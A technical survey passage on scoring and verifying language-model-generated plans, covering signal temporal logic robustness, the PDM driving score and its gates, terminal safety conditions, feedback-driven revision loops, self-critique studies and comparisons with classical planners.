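The soup simulation, in which the temperature must never go above 90 °C, can illustrate the main options. Let *T*ᵢ be the simulated temperature at step *i*, and *m*ᵢ = 90 − *T*ᵢ the remaining margin. The table scores two plans for heating a litre of soup, one for five minutes (peak 82 °C) and one for six (peak 92 °C). The probabilities and the 0.8 are invented.

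| Form of score | How to compute it | Five minutes | Six minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 if every *m*ᵢ ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of broken rules | Count the rules that the plan breaks | 0 | 1 |
| Worst-case margin | Smallest *m*ᵢ | 8 °C | −2 °C |
| Estimated probability of violation | Simulate *N* times under varied conditions, then divide the number of runs with a violation by *N* | 2% | 64% |
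| Gated average | Pass or fail, times a weighted average of other qualities | 0.8 | 0 |

A pass-or-fail score is the easiest to interpret, but it treats a peak of 82 °C the same as one of 89.9 °C. Counting violations shows whether a repair is making progress, and Rojas and colleagues tracked their power grids this way. However, the count treats a line at 101% of its rated load the same as one at 180%.

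An estimated probability comes closest to what a user wants to know. If 20 of 1,000 simulated runs break the rule, the estimate is 2%, give or take about 0.9 percentage points. But this estimate requires 1,000 simulations per plan, and its accuracy depends on the assumptions about how often a pot is half full or a burner runs hot.

### The worst-case margin

Signal temporal logic has a standard way to compute the worst-case margin of a whole formula, which logicians call its *robustness* and write as ρ. For a simple condition such as *T* ≤ 90, the robustness at one moment is the margin, 90 − *T*. The rest follows from a few rules:

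- For "φ and ψ", take the smaller of the two values.
- For "φ or ψ", take the larger.
- For "not φ", reverse the sign.
- For **G**φ ("always"), take the smallest value over all steps.
- For **F**φ ("eventually"), take the largest.

If the result is positive, the plan satisfies the formula. If it is negative, the plan breaks it.

Suppose the soup must also reach 75 °C at some point. The specification becomes **G**(*T* ≤ 90) ∧ **F**(*T* ≥ 75), and the five-minute plan scores

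ρ = min(90 − 82, 82 − 75) = min(8, 7) = 7

A four-minute plan peaks at 71 °C and scores min(19, −4) = −4. It fails because the soup is too cold, which is not dangerous, but you can't tell that from the score alone.

A plan with robustness ρ above ε will also still satisfy the formula if the simulator's temperatures are off by up to ε degrees. The main difficulty is mixing units. A specification might combine a margin of 7 °C with a clearance of 0.5 metres, and the minimum would be 0.5 (or 7, if the clearance were in centimetres), so someone has to decide how many degrees are equivalent to a metre. The minimum also ignores duration, so a plan that comes within a degree of the limit for one second scores the same as one that stays there for five minutes.

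*T3 Planner* (Li and Zhao, 2025) uses robustness to check a language model's plans for a robot moving around a simulated floor plan. The model writes a sequence of places to visit, assigns times to them, and then writes the code for a motion controller. A checker computes the robustness, ρ, at each stage, and if it is negative, the model tries again. The system uses the sign of ρ as a pass-or-fail test and makes little use of its size.

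With the strongest models, Li and Zhao's planner succeeded on more than 93% of instructions in a navigation test and more than 97% in a puzzle with locked rooms. AutoTAMP, an earlier system, did 30 to 40% worse. Part of that gap is probably due to better specifications. People had checked the formulas that Li and Zhao gave their planner, whereas AutoTAMP had to translate each instruction into logic itself, and most of its failures came from that step.

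### Gates and averages in the PDM score

Driving researchers most often use a gated average. The best-known one comes from PDM-Closed, a planner with hand-written rules and no language model. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) introduced the planner, which generated several trajectories, simulated each one and drove the one with the highest score. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, PDM-Closed scored 92 to 93 out of 100, while a simple car-following rule scored 76 to 77. A hybrid version won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams.

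*NAVSIM* (2024) turned the planner's scoring method into a benchmark measure, the PDM score, which researchers still used in late 2026. As *ReactDrive* (2026) gives it, with the default weights, the score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1. *iPad* (2025) describes the individual tests, which run ten times per second over a four-second plan.

| Term | Role | Test |
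|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | Gate | 0 if the car hits another road user and is at fault |
| DAC, drivable-area compliance | Gate | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area |
| TTC, time to collision | Weight 5 | 0 if the car is ever less than one second from a collision, assuming constant speed and direction |
| EP, ego progress | Weight 5 | Distance along the route, as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely cover |
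| C, comfort | Weight 2 | 0 if acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) exceeds a limit |

The first two terms multiply everything else, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero. *MORE* (2026) notes one exception, a softer penalty for hitting a static object.

Suppose a car is driving at 18 km/h when a van pulls out ahead. In one trajectory, the car keeps going and hits the van after 3.5 seconds. In the other, it brakes sharply and covers only 30% of the distance it could have covered safely.

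| | Keep going | Brake sharply |
|---|---|---|
| NC | 0 | 1 |
| DAC | 1 | 1 |
| TTC | 0 | 1 |
| EP | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted average alone | (0 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.58 | (5 + 1.5 + 0) / 12 = 0.54 |
| PDM score | 0 | 0.54 |

Without the gates, the trajectory that hits the van scores higher, because its smooth progress outweighs the failed time-to-collision test. Adding NC and DAC to the average as ordinary terms, each with a weight of 5, would rank the trajectories correctly, with 0.55 for the one that hits the van and 0.75 for the other. But a loop that released any plan scoring above 0.5 would still release the one that hits the van.

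A gate can also have little effect if scores are averaged after it is applied. *Latent-WAM* (2026) describes a score from another driving simulator, HUGSIM, that applies similar gates to each frame and then averages the frames. If a collision sets 2 of 40 frames to zero and the others are perfect, the average is still 0.95. HUGSIM also multiplies the average by the share of the route completed, so a crash that ends the drive lowers the score further.

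The NAVSIM benchmark replays the recorded movements of other cars, so it can test whether a plan would collide with them. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes a newer version of the score that adds gates for traffic lights and driving direction, and waives a penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. A verifier that checks a plan before the car moves has no such recording, so it has to forecast what everyone else will do.

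### Turning the benchmark into a verifier

*AutoAgent0* (2026) adapts the PDM score to check plans during simulated driving. A trained driving network proposes trajectories. If none passes the check, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) picks a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or going around an obstacle. The same verifier then checks the result.

A trajectory from the network has eight poses at half-second intervals, so it covers four seconds. At 36 km/h these poses are five metres apart, and a check of those poses alone could miss a pedestrian between two of them. The verifier therefore fills in the trajectory every tenth of a second and adjusts it so that the car never accelerates or brakes harder than set limits. It then computes

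PDMS = NC × DAC × TTC_ped × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × LK) / 12

LK is lane keeping. It replaces comfort because the controller, not the plan, determines the actual accelerations. TTC_ped is an extra gate that is zero if the time-to-collision test fails because of a pedestrian. Without it, a near miss with a pedestrian could still score 7/12, or 0.58, and pass.

The collision gate checks for collisions only within its own *veto horizon*, which is shorter than the plan. This horizon is 1.5 seconds for vehicles and static objects and 3 seconds for pedestrians, or the car's stopping time plus half a second if that is longer. At 18 km/h, with braking of 4 m/s², the car stops in 1.25 seconds, so the horizon for vehicles is 1.75 seconds. The trajectory that hits the van after 3.5 seconds would therefore pass this gate and could even get a perfect score.

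Replanning 20 times per simulated second reduces this risk. The van will come within the veto horizon while the car still has time to brake, provided that the forecast is right by then. But a pass does not mean that the whole four-second plan is free of collisions. In the main configuration, the verifier also tests the drivable area and the lane only at the end of the trajectory, so a plan that cuts across a pavement and returns to the road could pass. The paper states that passing the verifier does not establish safety over the entire trajectory.

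### Where to set the threshold

*AutoAgent0* turns scores into verdicts with a threshold of 0.43, chosen so that the verifier rejects any plan for which at least two of the three averaged terms are zero. Such a plan scores at most 5/12, or about 0.417, while a plan with only one zero term can pass.

This scoring method gives some very different plans the same score. A plan to stand still in a safe place makes no progress and scores 7/12, as does a plan that makes full progress but has a near miss with another car. Any threshold that rejects the near miss also rejects standing still, even though standing still is often the right thing to do.

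The researchers tried six thresholds on 34 difficult routes. The collision counts below follow from the paper's rates per route.

| Threshold | Routes completed successfully | Collisions | Routes that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71% | 6 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 85% | 4 | 2 |
| 0.43 | 88% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 82% | 5 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 76% | 1 | 8 |
| 0.84 | 65% | 0 | 12 |

At a threshold of 0.84, there were no collisions, but more than a third of the routes timed out. The trade-off between collisions and timeouts is clear, but the evidence for choosing exactly 0.43 is weak. Moving from 0.43 to 0.45 affects only the few plans that score between those values, yet collisions rose from two to five, a difference that could easily be chance.

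### How far ahead to look

A short horizon misses delayed harm. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested PDM-Closed on rare situations and found that it did worse with jaywalkers than the simple car-following rule it was built on. The researchers attributed this to the planner looking only two seconds ahead when choosing a speed.

The forecasts become less accurate further into the future. PDM-Closed assumed that every other road user would keep its current velocity. Suppose a car ahead is travelling at 10 metres per second and starts to brake gently, at 2 m/s². The table compares its real position with the forecast.

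| Seconds ahead | Forecast distance | Real distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 9 m | 1 m |
| 2 | 20 m | 16 m | 4 m |
| 4 | 40 m | 24 m | 16 m |
| 8 | 80 m | 25 m | 55 m |

Until the other car stops, the forecast error grows with the square of the time. After one second a safety margin can cover it, but after four seconds it is longer than three cars parked end to end. A verifier that relied on the eight-second forecast would approve plans to drive through the spot where the other car has stopped.

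Even with perfect forecasts, risk builds up along a plan. If each step has a probability *p* of a violation and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation in *n* steps is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1%, this gives:

| Steps | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |

To keep the total risk of a 50-step plan at 1%, each step could carry a risk of only about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. A verifier that approves each step because it is "99% safe" therefore gives little assurance that the whole plan is safe.

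Steps in a real plan are rarely independent. If the danger comes from one hidden fact, such as a worn brake pad, a plan that gets through the first step safely will probably get through the rest, and the total risk may be close to 1%. The total can never exceed the sum of the individual risks, which here is 50%. A verifier given only the risk at each step can therefore only place the plan's risk between 1% and 50%. Simulating whole plans avoids this problem because each run counts once, however many steps it contains.

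### Safe to the last step

A plan can obey every rule up to its last step and still make an accident unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a fallen tree 60 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s². The proposed plan is to keep the same speed for two seconds. The car covers 40 metres, hits nothing and ends 20 metres from the tree. But from speed *v*, with braking *b*, it needs

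*v*² / (2*b*) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. It will hit the tree at about 14 metres per second, whatever the next plan is.

Making the horizon longer would catch this case, but the same thing can happen at the end of any horizon. Control engineers instead add a *terminal condition*, a requirement on the plan's last state. They define a set of safe final states with two properties:

1. Every state in the set obeys the rules.
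2. From every state in the set, a known backup action is safe and leads to another state in the set.

For the car, the set could contain all states in which the distance to the tree is at least *v*²/(2*b*), with braking as the backup action. The two-second plan fails because it ends 20 metres from the tree, and the car needs 40 metres to stop. A plan that keeps the same speed for one second and brakes for the next passes, because it ends 22.5 metres from the tree at 15 metres per second, and the car needs exactly 22.5 metres to stop from that speed.

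The terminal condition protects the car even if the proposer later fails. Once a plan has passed, the car can follow it to the end and then use the backup action for as long as necessary. At the next step, the rest of the old plan plus one backup action is itself a safe plan, so at least one always exists. Engineers call this *recursive feasibility*. It requires an accurate model of the brakes and the tree, and a suitable set of final states, which can be hard to define. Being stopped is a safe final state on most roads, but not on a railway crossing, and it isn't possible for an aeroplane in flight.

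*AutoAgent0* extends the veto horizon to the stopping time, which serves a similar purpose but is a weaker check. It tests whether the planned trajectory is free of collisions for that long, but not whether the car could still stop at the end of it.

### When an optimizer finds no solution

An early driving system, described in *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), checked plans by testing whether a safe trajectory existed. GPT-4 chose a lane on a simulated highway, and a model-predictive controller then looked for a way to drive in that lane. Such a controller computes the best sequence of steering and acceleration over a short horizon, carries out the beginning and then computes a new sequence.

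The controller had to respect the car's dynamics, stay on the road and in the chosen lane, and keep a minimum distance from the predicted positions of other cars in that lane. Each predicted position was an interval, to allow for uncertainty. If the optimizer found a solution, GPT-4's lane choice passed. If no solution met the constraints, the system described the likely collision to GPT-4 and prompted it to choose another lane. If no lane worked, the car stayed in its lane and braked.

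This gives a pass-or-fail score, which is useful because a pass comes with a trajectory that the car can drive. But the published constraints contain no terminal condition, and the optimizer maximizes how far forward the car gets by the end of the horizon. A feasible trajectory could therefore end too close behind a slower car, and the next optimization problem might have no solution.

The results suggest that emergency braking greatly reduced collisions. In a lane-change test, the full system had no collisions in 17 episodes. Without the braking mode, it collided in 23.1% of episodes, which matches 3 out of 13 but no whole number out of 17. These samples are very small, but they suggest that the feasibility check was not enough by itself in this system.

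### Whether internal scores predict real ones

A verifier's score is useful only if plans with low scores turn out badly. Sharan, Pittaluga and colleagues (2024) tested this on the planner PDM-Closed in *LLM-ASSIST*. They wanted to use the planner for ordinary driving and call a language model only when the planner was likely to fail, so they needed the planner's scores to predict failure.

Researchers tested whether the scores PDM-Closed gives its own plans can warn of a bad drive. In each scenario of a nuPlan test set, PDM-Closed scored its best plan at each of 150 time steps. The researchers compared the lowest of these scores with the benchmark's score for the completed drive. For every possible threshold on the lowest score, they plotted the share of bad drives it would catch against the share of good drives it would wrongly flag, and concluded that the internal scores were a fairly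 reliable warning. The two scores used similar rules, so the test mainly measured whether PDM-Closed's constant-velocity forecasts were good enough.

When the best internal score fell below a threshold, the system prompted GPT-3 for new planner settings, such as a lower speed or a larger gap. It could do this up to four times, and if no plan reached the threshold, it followed the highest-scoring one. This raised the benchmark score from 92.5 to 93.1. The share of scenarios without an at-fault collision rose from 98.05% to 98.31%, an increase of about three scenarios out of 1,114. When GPT-3 wrote the trajectory itself, the score fell to 90.1, below that of PDM-Closed alone.

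PDM-Closed scored plans less reliably when it had more to choose from. With 8,505 candidates per step instead of 15, its benchmark score fell from 92.5 to 77.8, because a larger pool contains more bad plans that happen to score well. Progress improved, but the share of scenarios that passed the time-to-collision test fell from 93% to 63%.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the newer version of the PDM score, computed in two four-second stages, correlates strongly with the results of eight-second simulated drives. This supports using the score to compare planners. But a verifier has to judge individual plans, which is harder. A score can rank planners correctly on average and still misjudge many of their plans.

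In *PlanAgent* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, used a map of the scene to choose the lane, speed limit and acceleration limits for a car-following planner. A simulator scored the resulting plan, and GPT-4V had to try again if the score was below 0.75. Zheng and colleagues kept the simulation shorter than PDM-Closed's because both assumed that other cars would keep a constant velocity.

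On a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios in which other cars react, PlanAgent scored 76.8 with the check and 74.1 without it. PDM-Closed scored 75.2, so the language model beat the older planner only with the check. After three attempts, the system used the last plan even if it had failed, so the threshold did not guarantee a minimum score. The best results came from consulting GPT-4V every two seconds, which would not work in a moving car because each answer took about 5.6 seconds.

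### Scoring imagined futures

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reason–Imagine–Act*, replaced the constant-velocity forecast with a learned world model, a neural network trained on simulated driving to predict how a scene will change after each action. DeepSeek V3.2, a language model, chooses a manoeuvre such as "speed up" or "change lanes to the left". The system has a few versions of each manoeuvre, for example gentle, normal and fast. The world model predicts one second of driving for each version, and the system carries out the one with the lowest cost:

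*C* = 100 × [*d* < 3] + max(0, 8 − *d*)² + lane penalty

Here *d* is the smallest predicted distance to another road user, in metres. The square bracket equals 1 if *d* is below 3 and 0 otherwise. The lane penalty grows as the car moves further sideways, with more tolerance during a lane change. If every version is critically dangerous, a fixed rule such as emergency braking takes over.

The 100-point penalty works almost like a gate, since the other terms rarely get that large. But it makes the cost very sensitive to distance near three metres. A predicted distance of 3.1 metres adds 24 points to the cost, and one of 2.9 metres adds 126. The world model's predicted positions are off by 0.85 metres on average after one second, more than four times the difference between those two distances. Sun and colleagues argue that the predictions are accurate enough to rank the options, but they report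 only the prediction errors, not how often the ranking was right.

The driving systems differ most in what they check and in what happens when nothing passes.

| System | The language model chooses | Check | If nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A lane | Whether an optimizer finds a safe trajectory | Stay in lane and brake |
| Sharan and colleagues | Settings for PDM-Closed | Gated score with constant-velocity forecasts | Use the highest-scoring plan |
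| Zheng and colleagues | Settings for a car-following planner | Simulated score of at least 0.75 | Use the last plan |
| Sun and colleagues | A manoeuvre | Lowest cost over one second in a learned world model | Apply a fixed safety rule |

In 1,000 simulated drives, adding the world model raised the average share of the route completed from 61% to 80%, and the share of drives that reached their goal from 30% to 51%. Hard braking fell from 207 to 25 events per route. The collision rate fell from 0.4% to 0.2%, but that is a drop from four drives to two, which could easily be chance. The experiment also changed more than the check, because the low-level controller uses the world model's warnings to set its speed and following distance, and tended to drive more cautiously without them.

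Stop sign violations rose instead, from 0.01 to 0.09 per route, or from about 10 to about 90 in total. The average distance driven rose by less than a third, so longer drives probably explain only part of the increase. The cost formula includes distances to other road users and position in the lane, but has no term for stop signs.

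## Sending the verdict back for revision

When a plan fails its check, the system can add the verifier's feedback to the next prompt so that the language model can correct the mistake instead of starting again. This helps some models a great deal and others hardly at all, depending on what the feedback contains, where it comes from and whether the model can use it.

### The revision loop

```
history = empty
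repeat up to K times:
    plan = proposer(task, history)
    verdict, message = verifier(plan)
    if verdict is "pass":
        return plan
    add plan and message to history
return fallback
```

*K* is the budget, the largest number of plans the system will request.

A repair can introduce a new mistake, so the verifier must recheck the whole plan against every rule in each round. If it does, a sound verifier's guarantee holds no matter how many bad revisions the model proposes.

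Designers often set the limit on repairs without testing it. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, tested six loops for writing and translating software, with three inexpensive models and up to ten repairs. The first three or four repairs brought most of the improvement, and those after the fifth to seventh added almost none. In the simplest loop, the first repair multiplied the number of finished tasks by 3.7 on average, the second nearly doubled it, and the third added 12%. Planning loops may need a different limit, but the same test is easy to run on them.

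### What the message contains

The table shows messages a verifier could send about Plan A, which carries the soup to the dining room with the stove still on.

| Type of feedback | Message about Plan A |
|---|---|
| Rejection | The plan is not acceptable. |
| Score | The plan obeys the stove rule after 4 of its 6 steps. |
| First failing step | Step 5, "Go to the dining room", breaks the rule that the stove must be off whenever the robot is out of the kitchen. |
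| Full counterexample | Step 2 switches the stove on. It is still on after steps 3 and 4. After step 5, the robot is in the dining room and the stove is on, which breaks the rule. |
| Counterexample with a repair | The same, plus: switch the stove off before step 5. |

A bare rejection doesn't indicate whether the plan was impossible, missed the goal or broke a rule. A score shows whether a revision is an improvement, but it can also rise after the wrong change. Plan C, which returns to switch off the stove after serving the soup, would score 6 out of 8. That is better than Plan A's 4 out of 6, although both plans break the rule after two steps.

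When a plan is a fixed list of actions, giving the model a full counterexample is little more useful than identifying the step that failed, because the model could work out the rest of the counterexample from its own plan. A full counterexample is more useful when the plan is a program with branches, where the failure may occur only with certain sensor readings.

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) has a template for an even fuller report, which lists the failing step, the broken rule and its danger level, the cause, the objects involved and a suggested correction. The template also includes an instruction to reply "TASK_ABORT" if no safe plan is possible, because otherwise the model could only keep proposing plans.

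Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, measured which parts of a feedback message help a model repair its plan. They used 50 small text games, each with three rooms and a two-step goal. The model had four attempts to write a plan of up to four commands.

| Feedback after a failure | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 28% | 16% |
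| Failing command and its position | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus commands allowed at that point, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same, in labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

The list of allowed commands accounted for most of the gain, and the format hardly mattered. Extra attempts did not make up for missing information. On a subset of 15 games, the Qwen model with the original error message won four games whether it had four attempts or eight.

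The games were so small that a list of at most 12 commands could nearly give away the answer. A robot's verifier would also have to list only safe actions. If the modeller has written the stove rule as a separate constraint, going to the dining room is still possible at step 5, so a list of possible actions would include it even though it breaks the rule.

### Self-critique and outside verifiers

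If a language model could find the faults in its own plans, nobody would need to write a formal model for the verifier. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested this with GPT-4 on 100 Blocks World problems. GPT-4 solved 40 with a single guess, 55 when it critiqued and revised its own plans, and 88 when the feedback came from the verifier VAL.

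As the critic, GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 invalid final plans. This overstates how often it missed errors, because a run usually ended when the critic approved a plan, so most final plans were ones it had accepted. In a follow-up study with a broader set of Blocks World plans, GPT-4 approved 64 of 345 invalid ones, or 19%.

That study, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), covered four kinds of problem, with 100 examples of each. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, connected points must have different colours. The other two kinds were Blocks World and a version of it with scrambled names. Self-critique and feedback ran for up to 15 rounds. The figures are the percentages of problems solved. In the last two columns, the model received the same prompt every time, and the verifier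 picked out any correct answer.

| Problem | One guess | Self-critique | Verifier: right or wrong | Verifier: first error | 15 fresh guesses | 25 fresh guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocks World | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Scrambled Blocks World | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique did worse than a single guess on three of the four problems, although the small drop in the Game of 24 could be due to chance. In a separate test of its judgement, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings. A revision loop with such a critic discards good answers and often ends on a worse one.

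A sound verifier helped in every case, even when the model received no criticism. Asking for a new plan without giving feedback also uses less computation, because the prompt stays the same length. With feedback, each prompt includes all the earlier attempts, so the total text grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

Fresh guesses have a limit, too. If GPT-4 had an independent 40% chance on every Blocks World problem, 15 guesses would solve

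1 − (1 − 0.4)¹⁵ ≈ 99.95%

of them. The measured figure was 68%, so some problems must be ones that GPT-4 almost never solves, however often it tries.

Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback matters much less than having enough guesses and a sound verifier. Their results support this on three of the problems. But in Blocks World, the problem closest to robot planning, telling the model its first error raised success from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh guesses reached only 72%. So a diagnosis seems worth sending when the model represents the actions accurately enough to use it.

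### Better critics and reasoning models

The early failures of self-critique were partly due to the prompts. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had the model check its plans one action at a time, much as VAL does, and write out each new state. With worked examples and a majority vote over five critiques, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success in Blocks World rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. Feedback from VAL brought it to 91.5%.

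On a set of problems with up to seven blocks, self-critique without the vote raised success from 57.2% to 79.5%, while VAL's feedback raised it to 92.7%. In a test without the action definitions or the step-by-step instructions, the gain was only about one percentage point. In most of its remaining errors, the critic approved an invalid plan, which is more dangerous on a robot than rejecting a valid one.

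Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, produce better first plans. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that OpenAI's o1 was far better than earlier models on PlanBench, though it still left many problems unsolved. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much feedback helps different models. Its verifier combines VAL with a program that infers the goal a plan seems designed to reach, and the model can revise its plan up to five times.

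| Model | Blocks World, alone | With feedback | Scrambled names, alone | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 69.5% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 54.8% | 83.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 99.1% | 100% | 43.3% | 65.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 hardly needed feedback on the ordinary problems, but gained 22 points from it on the problems with scrambled names. The other two models solved almost none of the scrambled problems, even with accurate feedback.

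A loop can also cost less than a reasoning model. In a calendar-scheduling test from *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, o1-mini solved 94% of the problems for $2.70. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, solved 97% for $2.48 with a verifier and up to 50 attempts.

### Checking plans during the reasoning

A reasoning model may consider several plans before it answers, but the ordinary loop checks only the last one. Suppose a model drafts a plan that includes switching off the stove, then removes that step to shorten the plan and answers with the shorter version. The verifier would reject the answer without ever checking the good draft.

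Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, moved the check into the reasoning itself. Their system works as follows:

1. It pauses the model at words that often mark a change of direction, such as "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm", up to 20 times per attempt. It also pauses when the reasoning ends.
2. In a temporary copy of the conversation, it prompts the same model to write out the plan that its reasoning implies so far.
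3. VAL checks this draft.
4. The system deletes the temporary copy and responds to the verdict.

| Verdict on the draft | Response |
|---|---|
| Valid | Stop the reasoning and return this plan |
| Safe so far, but the goal is not reached | Let the model continue |
| Unsafe | Add the failing step and the reason to the model's reasoning, then continue |
| The same violation at three checkpoints in a row | Prompt the model to rethink its overall strategy |

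The method depends on extracting the draft accurately. Xu and colleagues wrote out the implied plans for 128 checkpoints by hand, and the extracted drafts matched 87.5% of them. GPT-4o matched only 62.5%, often failing because it completed an unfinished plan.

The experiment used 500 tasks, 100 in each of five standard planning domains: Blocks World, Logistics, Depots, Gripper and Miconic, where the planner runs a lift. The proposers were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In these domains, an "unsafe" plan is mostly one with an action whose preconditions do not hold, such as moving a block that has another on top of it. The experiment therefore shows how well the system repairs invalid plans. The system would treat the stove rule the same way if a modeller wrote it into the preconditions.

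| Method | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Stop at the first valid draft, with no feedback | 13.0% | 60.0% | 88.6% |
| Checks and feedback during reasoning | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| Revision after a finished plan fails | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| Both kinds of check | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |

For the 14B model, ordinary revision after the reasoning worked better than checks during it, and combining the two worked best. The combination also produced slightly less text than revision alone. With the 32B model, the combination averaged 116 seconds per task, compared with 132 for a single attempt, because it could stop as soon as a valid draft appeared.

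Some models overwrote valid plans. In Miconic, 27 of the 32B model's 32 failed runs (84.4%) came after a valid draft. Only two such failures occurred in the other four domains, so the share across all five was 33.7% (29 of 86). For the 14B model, the share was 11.5%. Stopping at the first valid draft rescued 29 tasks for the 32B model and 26 for the 14B, which matches these shares.

More often, the models failed to correct bad drafts. After an unsafe draft, they changed their existing actions by the next checkpoint only 32% to 37% of the time. Otherwise, they kept the faulty steps, sometimes adding more after them. The 32B model took an average of 2.0 checkpoints to get from an unsafe draft to a safe one with the verifier's messages, compared with 3.9 without them.

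The study did not test new attempts made without feedback. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, three such attempts by the 14B model would solve 1 − (1 − 0.548)³ = 90.8% of the tasks, the same as the full system. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so attempts without feedback would probably solve fewer, but the experiment does not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts.

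Xu and colleagues also tested the 14B model on VirtualHome, a simulated household. Its success rate rose from 20% with one attempt to 59% with checks during reasoning and 69% with both kinds of check. To reach 69%, the model generated more than six times as much text as it did with one attempt.

### A classical planner solved every task

Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 500 tasks in the main experiment without a language model or revisions, so these tasks give no practical reason to use the more complicated system.

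Xu and colleagues reply that they are interested in a different setting, where a language model is useful for interpreting tasks flexibly and writing plans directly. They point to VirtualHome, which has a validator for action sequences but no ready-made planner.

The reply is reasonable for VirtualHome but not for the five standard domains. VAL reads the same PDDL files that Fast Downward needs to find a plan, and if somebody has already written them, little is left to interpret. Even in VirtualHome, the lack of a planner may be only an engineering problem. A program that can test whether an action is possible and compute the next state can, in principle, search for a plan by trying actions, although a large household would make this slow.

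The case for using a language model is stronger when a conventional planner runs out of time. In competition-style tests by Corrêa and colleagues, conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks in the Childsnack domain, where the best planner solved 31, but only 16 in Rovers, where the best planner solved 34. The two methods fail on different tasks, so a system can use both. Running the planner first makes sense because it needs only one processor core and often finishes within seconds, while the language model needs a cluster of specialised chips.

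When all the names were scrambled, Gemini solved 231 of the 360 tasks instead of 245, and GPT-5 solved 152 instead of 205. The planners' results did not change. Language models therefore propose better plans when the names in the world model are meaningful.

Another case is a request whose wording does not match the world model, such as when the user asks for a "mug" and the model lists only a "cup". On two sets of such tasks, *EvoPlan* (2026) reports success rates of 98% to 100% for a system that combines a language model with VAL. Fast Downward solved 44% of one set and none of the other. This shows that something has to translate the request into the world model's terms, but that component does not also have to write the plan.

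In the repair loop by Jiang and colleagues, the language model writes the PDDL problem and a planner solves it. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026), the language model instead writes a heuristic, a function that estimates how promising each state is, and a planner uses it to guide the search. A poor heuristic can slow the search, but each step must still be valid under the world model.

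*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) summarises recent evidence that models which write the formal problem can do better than those which plan directly, but omit parts of the meaning and struggle with large problems.

A language model is worth using as the proposer for the problems with multiple checkers that Kambhampati and colleagues had in mind. It is also worth using when the only world model is a simulator that no planner can search quickly enough, or when a planner has already failed.

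### Why loops stall

Many loops use up their budget without finding a plan, even with a perfect verifier. Often the model repeats the same mistake. Xu and colleagues saw models move a block before clearing the one above it, then repeat the error after receiving the diagnosis.

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this with questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. A model had up to ten attempts at each question, and after each wrong answer a second model, which had the correct answer, explained the error without giving the answer away. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the level they could have reached by using all the feedback. In multiple-choice tests, they often returned to an option that had already been marked wrong.

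Most of the remaining errors occurred when the feedback was clear and the model failed to use it. More detailed feedback still helped considerably. Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME with detailed explanations, about 27 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Forbidding earlier answers and making the model's output more random also helped, but did not eliminate the errors.

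A planning loop can detect exact repeats by comparing each new plan with the earlier ones in its history. The repair prompt in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* includes every earlier attempt and the reason it failed, so that the model can avoid repeating them. If the model still repeats a plan, the system can clear the history and request a new one.

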